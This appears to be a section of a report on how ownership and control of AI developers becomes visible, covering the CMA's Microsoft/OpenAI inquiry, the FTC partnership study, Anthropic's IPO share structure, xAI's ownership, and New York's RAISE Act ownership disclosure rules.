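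Companies have ordinary reasons to put such terms in a contract. A contract can include prices and technical details that rivals should not see, and the parties can usually amend it without asking the shareholders. But a contract with the company may not be enough. If Marram's shareholders elect its directors, the contract cannot put Dana's candidate on the board, so she would also want Ben to promise to vote for the candidate.

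Conditional terms are especially hard to spot from outside because they can shift power years after the parties sign. Some of Microsoft's rights at OpenAI depended on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI had described as a system that matches or exceeds humans at most economically valuable cognitive tasks. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early and use that to end or change those rights.

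### Three levels of control in UK merger law

UK law recognises three levels of control, which the regulator explains in the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025):

- **Material influence** is the ability to affect a company's policy, for example by vetoing proposals.
- **De facto control** is the ability to determine that policy in practice.
- **A controlling interest** is full legal control, normally through a majority of the votes.

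"Policy" here means how the company behaves in the market, including its strategic direction and its ability to set and achieve commercial objectives. Moving from a lower level of control to a higher one can count as a merger, even if the parties already had a close relationship. The CMA must also find a sufficient connection with the UK, based either on the target's UK turnover or on the two companies together supplying more than 25 per cent of some product or service.

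The CMA draws no precise line between material influence and de facto control. It considers votes, board seats and whether a company depends on a supplier or lender. Dana's vetoes would count towards material influence over Marram. If Marram also had nowhere else to buy computing power, the CMA might ask whether Dana was effectively choosing Marram's strategy.

### How the CMA came to investigate

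Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021 and $10 billion in January 2023. The CMA redacted the 2021 figure from its published decision as commercially confidential but gave the total as $13 billion, so the 2021 investment must have been about $2 billion.

Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, Microsoft could appoint a director to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Microsoft never used this right, so a list of directors would not have revealed it, and the 2023 agreements omitted it. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) notes that one person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for over three years. A list of directors would have shown that overlap, but the person did not hold the OpenAI seat through Microsoft's right to appoint a director.

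The CMA did not investigate the original investment in 2019, when AI was at an earlier stage and OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. In February 2023 Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the latest agreement. The CMA decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and that the new agreement had not changed this. By then it was too late to review the acquisition of that influence, because the CMA has four months to order an in-depth investigation of a completed merger, counted from the merger or from when it receives the material facts, whichever is later.

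The crisis at OpenAI in November 2023 gave the CMA a new reason to examine Microsoft's relationship with the company. After the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, Microsoft announced that it had hired him and offered jobs to any OpenAI staff who wanted to follow. OpenAI announced his return four days after the dismissal. The CMA considered it reasonably likely that Microsoft had moved from influencing OpenAI to controlling it, and on 8 December it asked for comments.

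### The evidence behind the decision

The CMA sent Microsoft and OpenAI formal demands for information under section 109 of the Enterprise Act, and they answered in several rounds between December 2023 and October 2024. It also read internal documents dating back to the negotiations over the 2023 agreements.

The documents mattered because the companies' accounts conflicted and changed. In May 2024 Microsoft accepted that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019. In a paper sent later that month, OpenAI argued that Microsoft had neither material influence nor control. In September it gave a different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to "five critical inputs". The CMA redacted the names of the inputs and what OpenAI said about them. OpenAI also gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers.

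OpenAI may have changed its answers for tactical reasons. It was planning to restructure, and in October it told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use its leverage over the restructuring to gain more influence. OpenAI may also have gained more experience of the arrangement. In either case, a regulator that had relied on OpenAI's first answers would have had a misleading picture.

Another disagreement concerned contract terms that required one company's consent to certain commercial activities. Both companies initially described these terms similarly, but the CMA found "numerous instances" in their internal documents that suggested otherwise. The published text omits what happened in those instances but gives two examples from early 2023. OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company that competed with a Microsoft product, and the collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI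 also discussed putting ChatGPT features on Apple devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content for it to make a deal.

### What the CMA concluded

On 5 March 2025 the CMA found that Microsoft had a "high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but not de facto control, and it did not find a controlling interest. It focused on de facto control because Microsoft had few formal governance rights and the nonprofit managed OpenAI.

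The CMA considered three sources of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. As the largest investor, Microsoft had regular contact with OpenAI's senior managers and had used its position to affect commercial policy. As the exclusive supplier of computing power for several years, it could put significant pressure on OpenAI. The consent terms and Microsoft's exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology gave it some influence over what OpenAI could sell and whom it could work with.

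The CMA's findings on November 2023 more strongly support the view that OpenAI was independent. OpenAI's board gave Microsoft less than an hour's notice before announcing that it had dismissed Altman. Microsoft then had little direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and OpenAI's executives. The CMA thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but it also gave significant credit to OpenAI's managers and staff. Altman consulted Microsoft about the proposed new board, but the CMA concluded that Microsoft's role was not decisive.

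Several later events also counted against a finding that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion, much of it from other investors, and arranged a $4.4 billion credit facility with a group of banks. The nonprofit's board grew from four members to ten, most of them independent. In December 2023 Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to the board, but it gave up that right in July 2024. On 21 January 2025 Microsoft announced that OpenAI could now obtain new computing capacity elsewhere if Microsoft did not use its right of first refusal. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their own software.

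Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI at the start and still had no more than that, so its level of control had not changed. The CMA therefore had no merger to review and did not have to decide whether the partnership harmed competition. It warned that its decision did not rule out competition concerns.

The decision is convincing about Microsoft's position in March 2025 but leaves open whether Microsoft had de facto control earlier. The CMA gave particular weight to recent changes that reduced OpenAI's reliance on Microsoft, and the new terms for computing power, announced in January, had been public for only six weeks. In mid-2023 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, held an exclusive licence and was by far its largest investor. The inquiry itself may have helped reduce Microsoft's influence. Press reports cited by the FTC's staff linked Microsoft's departure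 as board observer to scrutiny by competition regulators, but OpenAI's rapidly growing need for computing power is enough to explain the January changes.

The description of Microsoft's vetoes as "typical financial investor protections" also needs qualifying. In a footnote about the planned restructuring, the CMA discusses a right whose name it redacted. It classes the right as a type of investor protection, but considers the way Microsoft may have used it consistent with a high degree of influence. A standard clause can give its holder a great deal of bargaining power when a company needs consent to restructure.

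### The same test at Anthropic and Mistral

The CMA also examined Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, in which both companies hold non-voting shares. According to FTC staff, the CMA opened its investigations in August and October 2024 and had closed both by January 2025. Neither led to an in-depth review. The lack of voting rights alone would not have settled either case, because the CMA also looks at supply and finance.

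In an earlier case about Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, the CMA had identified commitments to buy computing power, distribution agreements and the prospect of future collaboration as possible sources of influence. It decided that this partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation either. The test therefore lets the CMA consider many kinds of evidence, but a partner can have real influence without the CMA finding a merger to review.

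### The FTC's study of AI partnerships

The FTC used a different power, Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it require companies to answer questions about their business and their relations with other companies, even when it is not enforcing a particular law. In January 2024 it sent orders to five companies involved in three partnerships: Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Anthropic.

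The orders asked for every agreement and related document, expressly including side letters. The companies had to explain the partner's influence over products, prices and staffing, list the subjects and dates of regular meetings, and identify any governance rights. They also had to hand over anything they had given other governments in related investigations, which would include answers to the CMA.

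Premerger filings would not have provided this information. The staff's report cites an earlier FTC study of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft, which found 616 deals that the companies did not have to report under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Of these, 94 exceeded the Act's size threshold but were not reportable for other reasons.

Staff published their report on the partnerships in January 2025. They found a wide range of contract rights, though not every partnership included all of them:

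- **Consultation and notice.** At least one partnership gave the cloud company's executives an opportunity to consult with or advise the developer. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions.
- **Product launches.** At least one developer could not release a model through its own service before making it available on its partner's cloud, or offer substantially better models through its own service.
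- **Spending.** Developers agreed to spend a large part of their partner's investment on that partner's cloud services.
- **Technology and staff.** Cloud companies gained access to models, source code or training methods in several partnerships, and in at least one case the partners could exchange employees.
- **Financial information.** At least one contract required the exchange of financial and performance data. One cloud company also saw weekly trends in its partner's revenue.

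Few of these rights would make anyone a controlling shareholder, but together they can give a partner early knowledge of a developer's plans and some power to influence them. Early notice of a decision is useful mainly to a partner with a way to oppose it, such as a veto or control over scarce computing power. The staff noted that companies had used their consultation and control rights to varying degrees, and did not try to decide whether any company controlled another.

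The FTC has to protect trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so its staff combined some findings in the report, removed company names from others and blacked out parts of the text. Readers can learn that "at least one" partnership includes a certain right, but often can't tell whether Microsoft, Amazon or Google holds it. The report is therefore more useful for learning what AI contracts can contain than for learning about any one developer.

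The staff wrote that they knew of no public disclosure about the nature of Microsoft's ownership in OpenAI. They cited public reports that Microsoft's share of the profits was capped at $92 billion. More than a year later, evidence in Elon Musk's court case against OpenAI and Microsoft showed that Microsoft had targeted a return of the same amount in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

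### How Microsoft's rights have changed since

Microsoft and OpenAI signed a new agreement when OpenAI restructured on 28 October 2025, and OpenAI (2025) published a summary. The two companies amended it again on 27 April 2026, and Microsoft (2026) published a summary. Over the three years covered by the table, Microsoft gave up most of its exclusive rights.

| Subject | 2023 agreements | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
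|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | First refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure cloud services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Where OpenAI can sell its products | Only on Azure | API only on Azure | API mainly on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but products normally launch first on Azure |
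| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, with exceptions including AGI | Exclusive, with the same exceptions | Exclusive until AGI; access to models and products through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032, but not exclusive |
| Revenue payments | Each company pays the other | Each company pays the other | Sharing continues until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

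Under the October agreement, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, because an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration. The agreement also freed Microsoft to pursue AGI by itself or with others. Six months later, the companies made OpenAI's payments independent of its technological progress. The analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026) interpreted this to mean that the clause ending the payments at AGI was gone.

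The October agreement let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. The companies' April announcement mentions neither the research methods nor the panel, so an outsider cannot tell whether this deadline still applies.

Microsoft's influence as a supplier has probably fallen since the CMA's decision, because OpenAI can now use other cloud companies. Directions on Microsoft reports that Microsoft suggested it might dispute OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon, a rival cloud provider, but did not go to court.

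After the restructuring, Microsoft held a 27 per cent stake in OpenAI, counting securities that could become shares. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, the stake would have been 32.5 per cent. Under the 2023 agreement, Microsoft could vote only on investor protections. It now holds a stake in a corporation, but the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors. Neither the October nor the April summary mentions whether Microsoft has any vetoes or information rights.

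Microsoft's stock market filings show more about its financial dealings with OpenAI than about control, such as either company's power to block the other's actions. Its annual report recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026, and OpenAI owed it $6 billion at the end of that year, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026).

### How long it took, and what outsiders could have known

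The CMA took 15 months from its request for comments to reach a decision. Its *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* dates the launch of the formal inquiry to 4 March 2025 and the decision to 5 March. The CMA spent the earlier months gathering and assessing evidence. Macfarlanes, a law firm, attributes the delay partly to the large volume of internal documents and to changes in the partnership during the investigation. The CMA published its full reasons on 15 April, almost six years after Microsoft's first investment.

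By the end of 2023, even a regulator without compulsory powers could have found enough public information to suggest that Microsoft had considerable influence over OpenAI. Microsoft had announced that it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and newspapers had reported the size of its investment. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had said publicly that Microsoft had all the rights it needed to continue the work if OpenAI disappeared.

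Such a regulator would probably have lacked the details needed to judge how far that influence went. It could not have compared OpenAI's statements with internal messages or learned how the consent terms worked in practice. It would have had little basis for choosing between Microsoft's and OpenAI's conflicting accounts in May 2024. Microsoft did provide some information voluntarily, sending the CMA its briefing note in February 2023 without waiting for an investigation.

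After receiving that note, the CMA initially thought that Microsoft had material influence but had not gained a higher level of control. Its final decision two years later was much the same. The CMA spent most of the investigation testing how Microsoft used its rights, which was harder than finding out what they were. If the companies had been required to send the CMA each agreement when they signed it, the CMA would have known in 2019 about the unused right to appoint a director. It would still have needed the internal documents to find out how much influence Microsoft had in practice.

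## Anthropic and xAI: what courts and stock market filings brought to light

The regulators that examined Microsoft's rights at OpenAI redacted much of what they found. The public learned most of what it knows about the ownership of Anthropic and xAI from courts, leaks and stock market filings. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June 2026, and Anthropic listed in November.

### How Anthropic's ownership became public

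| Date | What outsiders learned | Route |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Who was buying most of FTX's stake | Bankruptcy court filings |
| March 2025 | Google owned 14 per cent, without votes | Court documents |
| 1 June 2026 | Anthropic had submitted a confidential draft registration statement | Company announcement |
| 18 August 2026 | The founders would get extra votes | Press report with unnamed sources |
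| Late September 2026 | A company owned by the founders would have 50.1 per cent of the votes | Leaked draft |
| 26 October 2026 | The full share structure | Public registration statement |
| 10 November 2026 | The number of shares and the price range | Amended statement |
| 17 November 2026 | Amazon would own 14.7 per cent and Google 13.7 per cent | Amended statement |
| 18 November 2026 | The final price, $83 a share | Company announcement |
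| 19 November 2026 | The market's valuation of Anthropic | First day of trading |

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, held roughly 8 per cent of Anthropic from an investment in 2021. After FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold about two-thirds of the shares to institutional buyers in 2024 and the rest later that year. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* gives the reported price of the first sale as $884 million. Because the estate was raising money for FTX's creditors, it needed a judge's approval and filed the terms with the court, including the buyers' names. The largest buyer was a subsidiary of Mubadala, an investment fund of the Abu Dhabi government. When OpenAI's staff sold $1.5 billion of stock later in 2024, nobody had to publish the buyers' names.

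Court documents obtained by *The New York Times* revealed that Google owned 14 per cent of Anthropic, had no votes or board seats, and was contractually limited to a 15 per cent stake. As late as June 2026, Nolan (2026) described Amazon's holding as a mixture of preferred stock and convertible notes with undisclosed conversion terms, so outsiders could not calculate how much of Anthropic Amazon might eventually own.

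When Anthropic announced its confidential draft that month, it had not yet set the number of shares or the price. SEC staff could read the draft for almost five months before the public could. In the meantime, analysts had to guess about control. PitchBook (2026), which collects data on private companies, listed founder control as an unknown. Augment expected that Anthropic, unlike most technology companies, would not ask public investors to accept founders with extra votes.

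That expectation was wrong. On 18 August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the founders would get such votes, citing two unnamed people. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) noted on 6 September that no public document yet contained the terms. Later that month, Reuters obtained a copy of the draft and described the structure in detail, in a report that Ya Libnan republished as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). The public therefore learned, about four weeks before Anthropic published its registration statement, how the founders would keep control.

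Anthropic published the statement 23 days before it set the share price. The percentages for Amazon and Google come from a filing on 17 November, the day investors' orders were due to close, according to *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic sold the shares at $83, above its published range of $70 to $78 (Anthropic, 2026).

### One share with 50.1 per cent of the votes

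Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. These classes separate economic stakes, votes and the right to appoint directors more completely than share structures at most listed companies do.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on Anthropic's value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and earlier investors | Yes | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | On certain limited matters |
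| F | The founders' company, Founder LLC (one share) | None | 50.1 per cent of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects a majority of the board |

The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. Its votes rise and fall with the number of Class A shares, so that it always has 50.1 per cent of the total. If Class A shareholders have *A* votes, the Class F share has

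(0.501 ÷ 0.499) × *A* ≈ 1.004 × *A*.

With 7 billion Class A shares outstanding, the Class F share has about 7.03 billion votes. If Anthropic issues another billion, the Class F share gains about a billion votes. Issuing new shares therefore does not reduce the founders' share of the votes, as it normally would.

Founder LLC has seven members: Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how to vote the share, so any four members are enough (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If there is no majority, the share's votes are split the same way as the Class A shareholders' votes, according to Lichtenberg.

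Anthropic's use of the word "founder" would have misled an outsider trying to work out who belonged to the group. On 14 October the company publicly called Ben Mann a cofounder. Twelve days later it stated in a footnote to the registration statement that he was not a member of Founder LLC and would have no part in its votes (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*).

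The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their share of the votes. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, Lichtenberg reports, or 1.68 billion in total. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) takes a figure of 13.09 billion shares outstanding after the offering from the filing of 10 November. On that count the founders own

1.68 ÷ 13.09 ≈ 12.8 per cent

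of the company. Adding the staff's options and restricted stock units reduces this to about 10.5 per cent. It falls to just under 10 per cent if Amazon also converts its notes into shares.

The founders can also vote their Class A shares, which raises their combined voting power from 50.1 per cent to about 61 per cent if all seven vote the same way. Amazon holds 33.9 per cent of Class N and 14.7 per cent of all stock, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最新招股文件* (2026). Class N must therefore make up about 43 per cent of the stock, which leaves roughly 7.4 billion Class A shares. The founders own about 23 per cent of those, which carry another 11 per cent of the total vote.

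The founders' economic stake could shrink considerably without affecting the Class F share. They have promised to give away 80 per cent of their Anthropic equity, and Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98 per cent and still have a say in Founder LLC. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.25 per cent of Anthropic and still hold a majority of the general votes.

Anthropic argues that the seven are especially well suited to protect its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. It also warns that their decisions may conflict with shareholders' financial interests. Wise objects that shareholders have to take the founders' suitability on faith. The usual evidence on founder control is about stock performance. Lichtenberg cites data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, showing that shares of technology companies that listed with more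 than one class of stock later outperformed comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years. That may reassure investors, but it doesn't show whether founders make good decisions about dangerous technology.

### The Trust's majority on the board

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, uses its Class T share to elect four of the seven directors, so the founders' votes do not let them choose most of the board. Founder LLC has a majority of the votes for the other three seats and can decide who fills them. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of these seats, and Anthropic had not yet named the third director when it drafted its filing.

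Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected the two Amodeis, and investors with voting preferred stock elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. The pseudonymous writer loops worked this out in October from Anthropic's charter and company announcements (*Anthropic's corporate structure*, 2026). The listing therefore replaced the outside investors' seat with one that the founders can fill.

It is less clear how much the founders' share of the vote grew. They probably had considerable influence over the two ordinary seats already, since investors in private companies usually hold preferred stock, which leaves founders and staff with most of the common stock. But each founder owned only about 2 per cent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Without the Class F share, other shareholders could have outvoted them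 after the listing.

The Trust's directors had already lost their board majority for a time while Anthropic was private, without anyone buying or selling a share. Jay Kreps, who held one of the Trust's seats, resigned in May 2026, and the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left Trust-elected directors in three of the six occupied seats. By loops' reading of the charter, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he and the other two directors could have outvoted the Trust's three. There is no sign that such a vote took place, and the Trust could have restored its majority by filling the seat.

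Changes among the trustees matter for the same reason. The trustees elect their own successors. Two of the four in office at the time of the listing, former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and physicist Christopher Stubbs, had joined since June, and the fifth seat was empty. Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment, but the Trust did not have to file anything publicly before the listing, according to loops.

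Anthropic's charter requires the company to give the Trust the kind of advance notice that regulators lack. The notice covers certain actions, including a transfer of a majority of the company's shares or of a sufficiently capable AI model, and gives the Trust's directors a chance to object. It would not alert anyone outside Anthropic, and the examples loops gives do not include a change in the Trust's own membership.

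Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees can overrule the Trust if they act together, presumably partly through the employees' Class E shares. If he is right, the Trust controls the board only while it has the support of either the founders or the staff. He also expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

The Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee that oversees nominations and governance, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

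### Large stakes without ordinary votes

Amazon and Google were together due to own about 28 per cent of Anthropic after the offering and a private sale of $26 billion in Class N stock. Neither can ordinarily vote its shares. The UK's CMA had examined both partnerships in 2024 without opening an in-depth review, but the filing of 17 November was the first document to show the two companies' exact percentages side by side.

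The same filing showed that Amazon's stake would rise from 14.7 to 23.8 per cent if it converted all its notes and nothing else changed. Anthropic would have to issue new shares equal to about 12 per cent of its existing stock, which would reduce Google's stake from 13.7 to about 12.2 per cent. The distribution of votes would not change, because the new shares would also be Class N.

A contract limits Google's stake. Google agreed to buy about $10 billion of stock in the private sale, but if the purchase would take it over an ownership threshold, it receives fewer shares and a note for the remaining money, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). This is consistent with the 15 per cent limit in the earlier court documents.

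Class N shares gain votes when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, because they generally convert to Class A. If Amazon sold its entire 14.7 per cent stake, the buyers, who may have no business relationship with Anthropic, would receive about 10 per cent of the general votes. Other Class A holders' voting power would fall by about a fifth, but the Class F share would keep its 50.1 per cent.

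Amazon and Google can also influence Anthropic as business partners. About 44 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11 per cent in 2023. These companies bill the customers, deduct fees and pass the rest to Anthropic. The filing describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A partner that handles so much of a company's income can influence it without holding votes, and the CMA would count this kind of dependence towards material influence. Before the listing, outsiders could see that the three companies sold Claude but not how much Anthropic relied on them.

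### X's owners, xAI's change of status and SpaceX's listing

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in 2022 and took it private, so its main shareholders no longer appeared in SEC filings. Former employees then sued the company over unpaid arbitration fees. The company filed a list of its owners under seal with a federal court in California. Courts use such lists to check whether a judge has a conflict of interest. The journalist Jacob Silverman asked the court to release the list, and the judge agreed in August 2024.

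The list had almost 100 names, including Twitter's co-founder Jack Dorsey, the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, and venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. It did not show how much each investor held. Some of the names were funds, whose own investors remained unknown.

The list came from a dispute about arbitration fees and named the owners of X, the social network. When xAI acquired X in exchange for shares in March 2025, the list also became a partial list of the AI developer's owners.

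Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as profit. The company had given up that status by May 2024, but the change went unnoticed until CNBC reported it in August 2025, using records from Nevada's secretary of state. During part of that time Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission, so journalists had an obvious reason to compare the two companies' legal forms.

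Unlike in the other cases, the xAI documents could be obtained without a dispute. Nevada had the information, but no official was responsible for noticing when an AI developer dropped a public commitment. Anthropic now has to describe its public benefit status in its stock market filings, where investors and reporters are likely to see any change.

SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026 and issued its final prospectus on 12 June, according to AllMind. Whoever controls SpaceX can therefore exercise formal control over xAI, its subsidiary. According to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan, SpaceX's listing concentrated power with Musk, while Anthropic's structure spreads it among seven people.

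The holdings of xAI's other investors are less visible. An investor on the 2024 list may have exchanged X shares for xAI shares and then for SpaceX shares. An outside investor with 5 per cent or less of a class of voting shares would not appear in the ownership table of SpaceX's prospectus. The Tomales Bay investors whose names ProPublica obtained held far too little to appear there, so a court again revealed names that a stock market listing would not have.

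### What listing makes visible

Outsiders learn the most about formal control from a stock market listing. Anthropic's filings give the votes attached to each class of shares, the names of Founder LLC's members and the possible size of Amazon's stake. These details became public without a lawsuit or an unnamed source. FinCEN would not have received the members' names, because it exempts US companies from reporting their owners.

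The information also has to stay reasonably current. A listed company must generally report a change in control or a charter amendment within four business days. Outside investors who pass 5 per cent of Class A shares must file under Section 13(d), and large investment managers must publish most of their listed US holdings every quarter. Before the listing, the investment firm Coatue's Anthropic stake, worth about $10.5 billion, was known only from an unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg. The stake was less than 1 per cent of the company, too small for the ownership table, but quarterly reports should cover any Class A shares that Coatue keeps.

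Past share sales are harder to reconstruct. Anthropic held a tender offer for staff in early 2026, and some investors could not buy as many shares as they wanted because employees preferred to keep theirs, according to Inshorts' *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares*, a summary of a Bloomberg report. A registration statement has to cover recent deals with directors, executives and holders of more than 5 per cent, but it does not have to name everyone who bought in an earlier tender offer or explain how each sale changed the balance of votes.

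Agreements among shareholders may become more fully public. In October, loops identified three that were not public: the Trust's founding agreement, a voting agreement that appears to bind the Trust, and an investors' rights agreement that probably gave the preferred investors' director some powers. The voting agreement matters most for judging the Trust's independence, because it could in principle commit the Trust to appoint directors in a certain way. The SEC's requirement to file material contracts is the most likely route to publication. The investors' rights agreement may now be mainly of historical interest, because such agreements usually lose most of their force when a company lists.

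Each member of Founder LLC can name successors in order of preference, and the names are kept secret, Dina reports. A member can lose a place by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Reuters counts successors towards the three as well, which fits better with a system that lets members name them. If so, people whom the public cannot yet identify could one day control 50.1 per cent of the votes. A known successor might face lobbying or threats, which is a good reason to keep the list from the public but does not explain why no regulator should see it.

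Control could also shift inside Founder LLC while its membership and its 50.1 per cent stay the same. Four of the seven members might agree privately to vote together on every issue, which would let them direct the Class F share whatever the other three wanted. Anthropic might not know about the agreement, or might not regard it as a change in control that it had to report. Even if Anthropic did report it, the SEC would have no general power to stop the agreement.

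## Ownership reporting in rules written for AI developers

Most laws aimed at AI developers deal with the dangers of their models and do not require developers to name their owners. New York's RAISE Act is an exception, requiring the largest developers to give a state office a list of their main owners from 1 January 2027. OpenAI has separately promised to notify the attorneys general of California and Delaware before certain changes in control.

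### New York's ownership statement

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, applies the ownership reporting duty to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

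Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment replaced a definition based on computing with the revenue test, narrowing the group of large developers. A laboratory that has raised $1 billion but has little revenue therefore owes no ownership statement, however capable its models are. The Corporate Transparency Act originally had the opposite gap, since it covered that laboratory and exempted the large developer.

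A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The main terms are in the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026):

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Private company | Names every person or entity that beneficially owns 5 per cent or more, and those who did so in the previous five years |
| Listed company, or subsidiary of one | Names only those who beneficially own 50 per cent or more |
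| Renewal | Every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model changes hands or the reported information changes materially |
| Recipient | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator |
| Penalty | $1,000 for each day without a statement or with false information uncorrected |

When New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, she promised an office to receive developers' reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers will fund the office, each paying a share of the cost of running the scheme, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Unlike New York's LLC Transparency Act, the RAISE Act sets its own ownership test, so FinCEN's exemptions for US companies do not weaken it.

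Of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, only OpenAI is likely to face the 5 per cent test when the law takes effect, because Anthropic is a listed company and xAI belongs to one. OpenAI's list would presumably start with the OpenAI Foundation and Microsoft, whose large stakes are already public, so any new information would be about other investors above 5 per cent. The list of former owners could also reveal a large investor who had sold their entire stake before the law existed.

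OpenAI may not face that test for long, because it filed preliminary paperwork for a stock market listing in June (AP, 2026). Once listed, it would have to name only holders of 50 per cent or more, and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft holds that much. Lawmakers may have expected stock market filings to name the other holders.

### What the New York list could miss

The Act does not define "beneficially own" or "interest", so it is unclear whether votes count as well as value. If votes count, Anthropic would have to name Founder LLC, which has 50.1 per cent of the general votes but no economic stake. If only value counts, Anthropic might not have to name anyone.

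If Marram Labs grew large enough to qualify, Ana and Ben would appear on its list, since each owns more than 5 per cent of the value. If Ben then gave Dana his irrevocable proxy, whether the list changed would depend on the office's interpretation. Under the securities law test, the power to vote shares is enough, so Dana would become a beneficial owner and Marram would have to file again. Under a test based on who owns the shares, the list would stay the same.

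The Act's definition of a "person" includes a group of people acting in concert, so several small shareholders who agreed to vote together could count as one owner. But the developer has to file the statement, and the Act does not require shareholders to tell the developer about their agreements. Elif directs 10 per cent of the votes at Corrie AI through three SPVs, but the company would see three holders below 5 per cent and could leave her out in good faith.

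The required list also names owners without giving the size of their stakes. An investor whose stake rose from 6 to 40 per cent would be on the list before and after, and the developer could argue that the reported information had not changed. The Act also does not set a number of days for filing after a change. The office can fix some of these gaps because it designs the form, decides what else the statement must contain and can write further rules.

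It is also unclear how much of an ownership statement the public can see. The Act exempts safety incident reports and certain risk assessments from New York's public records law, but it does not exempt ownership statements. A journalist could request one, although the general exceptions for trade secrets and personal privacy might let the office withhold parts of it. The office must also publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The exclusion of contact details suggests that lawmakers expected the list to include more than company names, but the Act does not expressly require the office to publish the owners.

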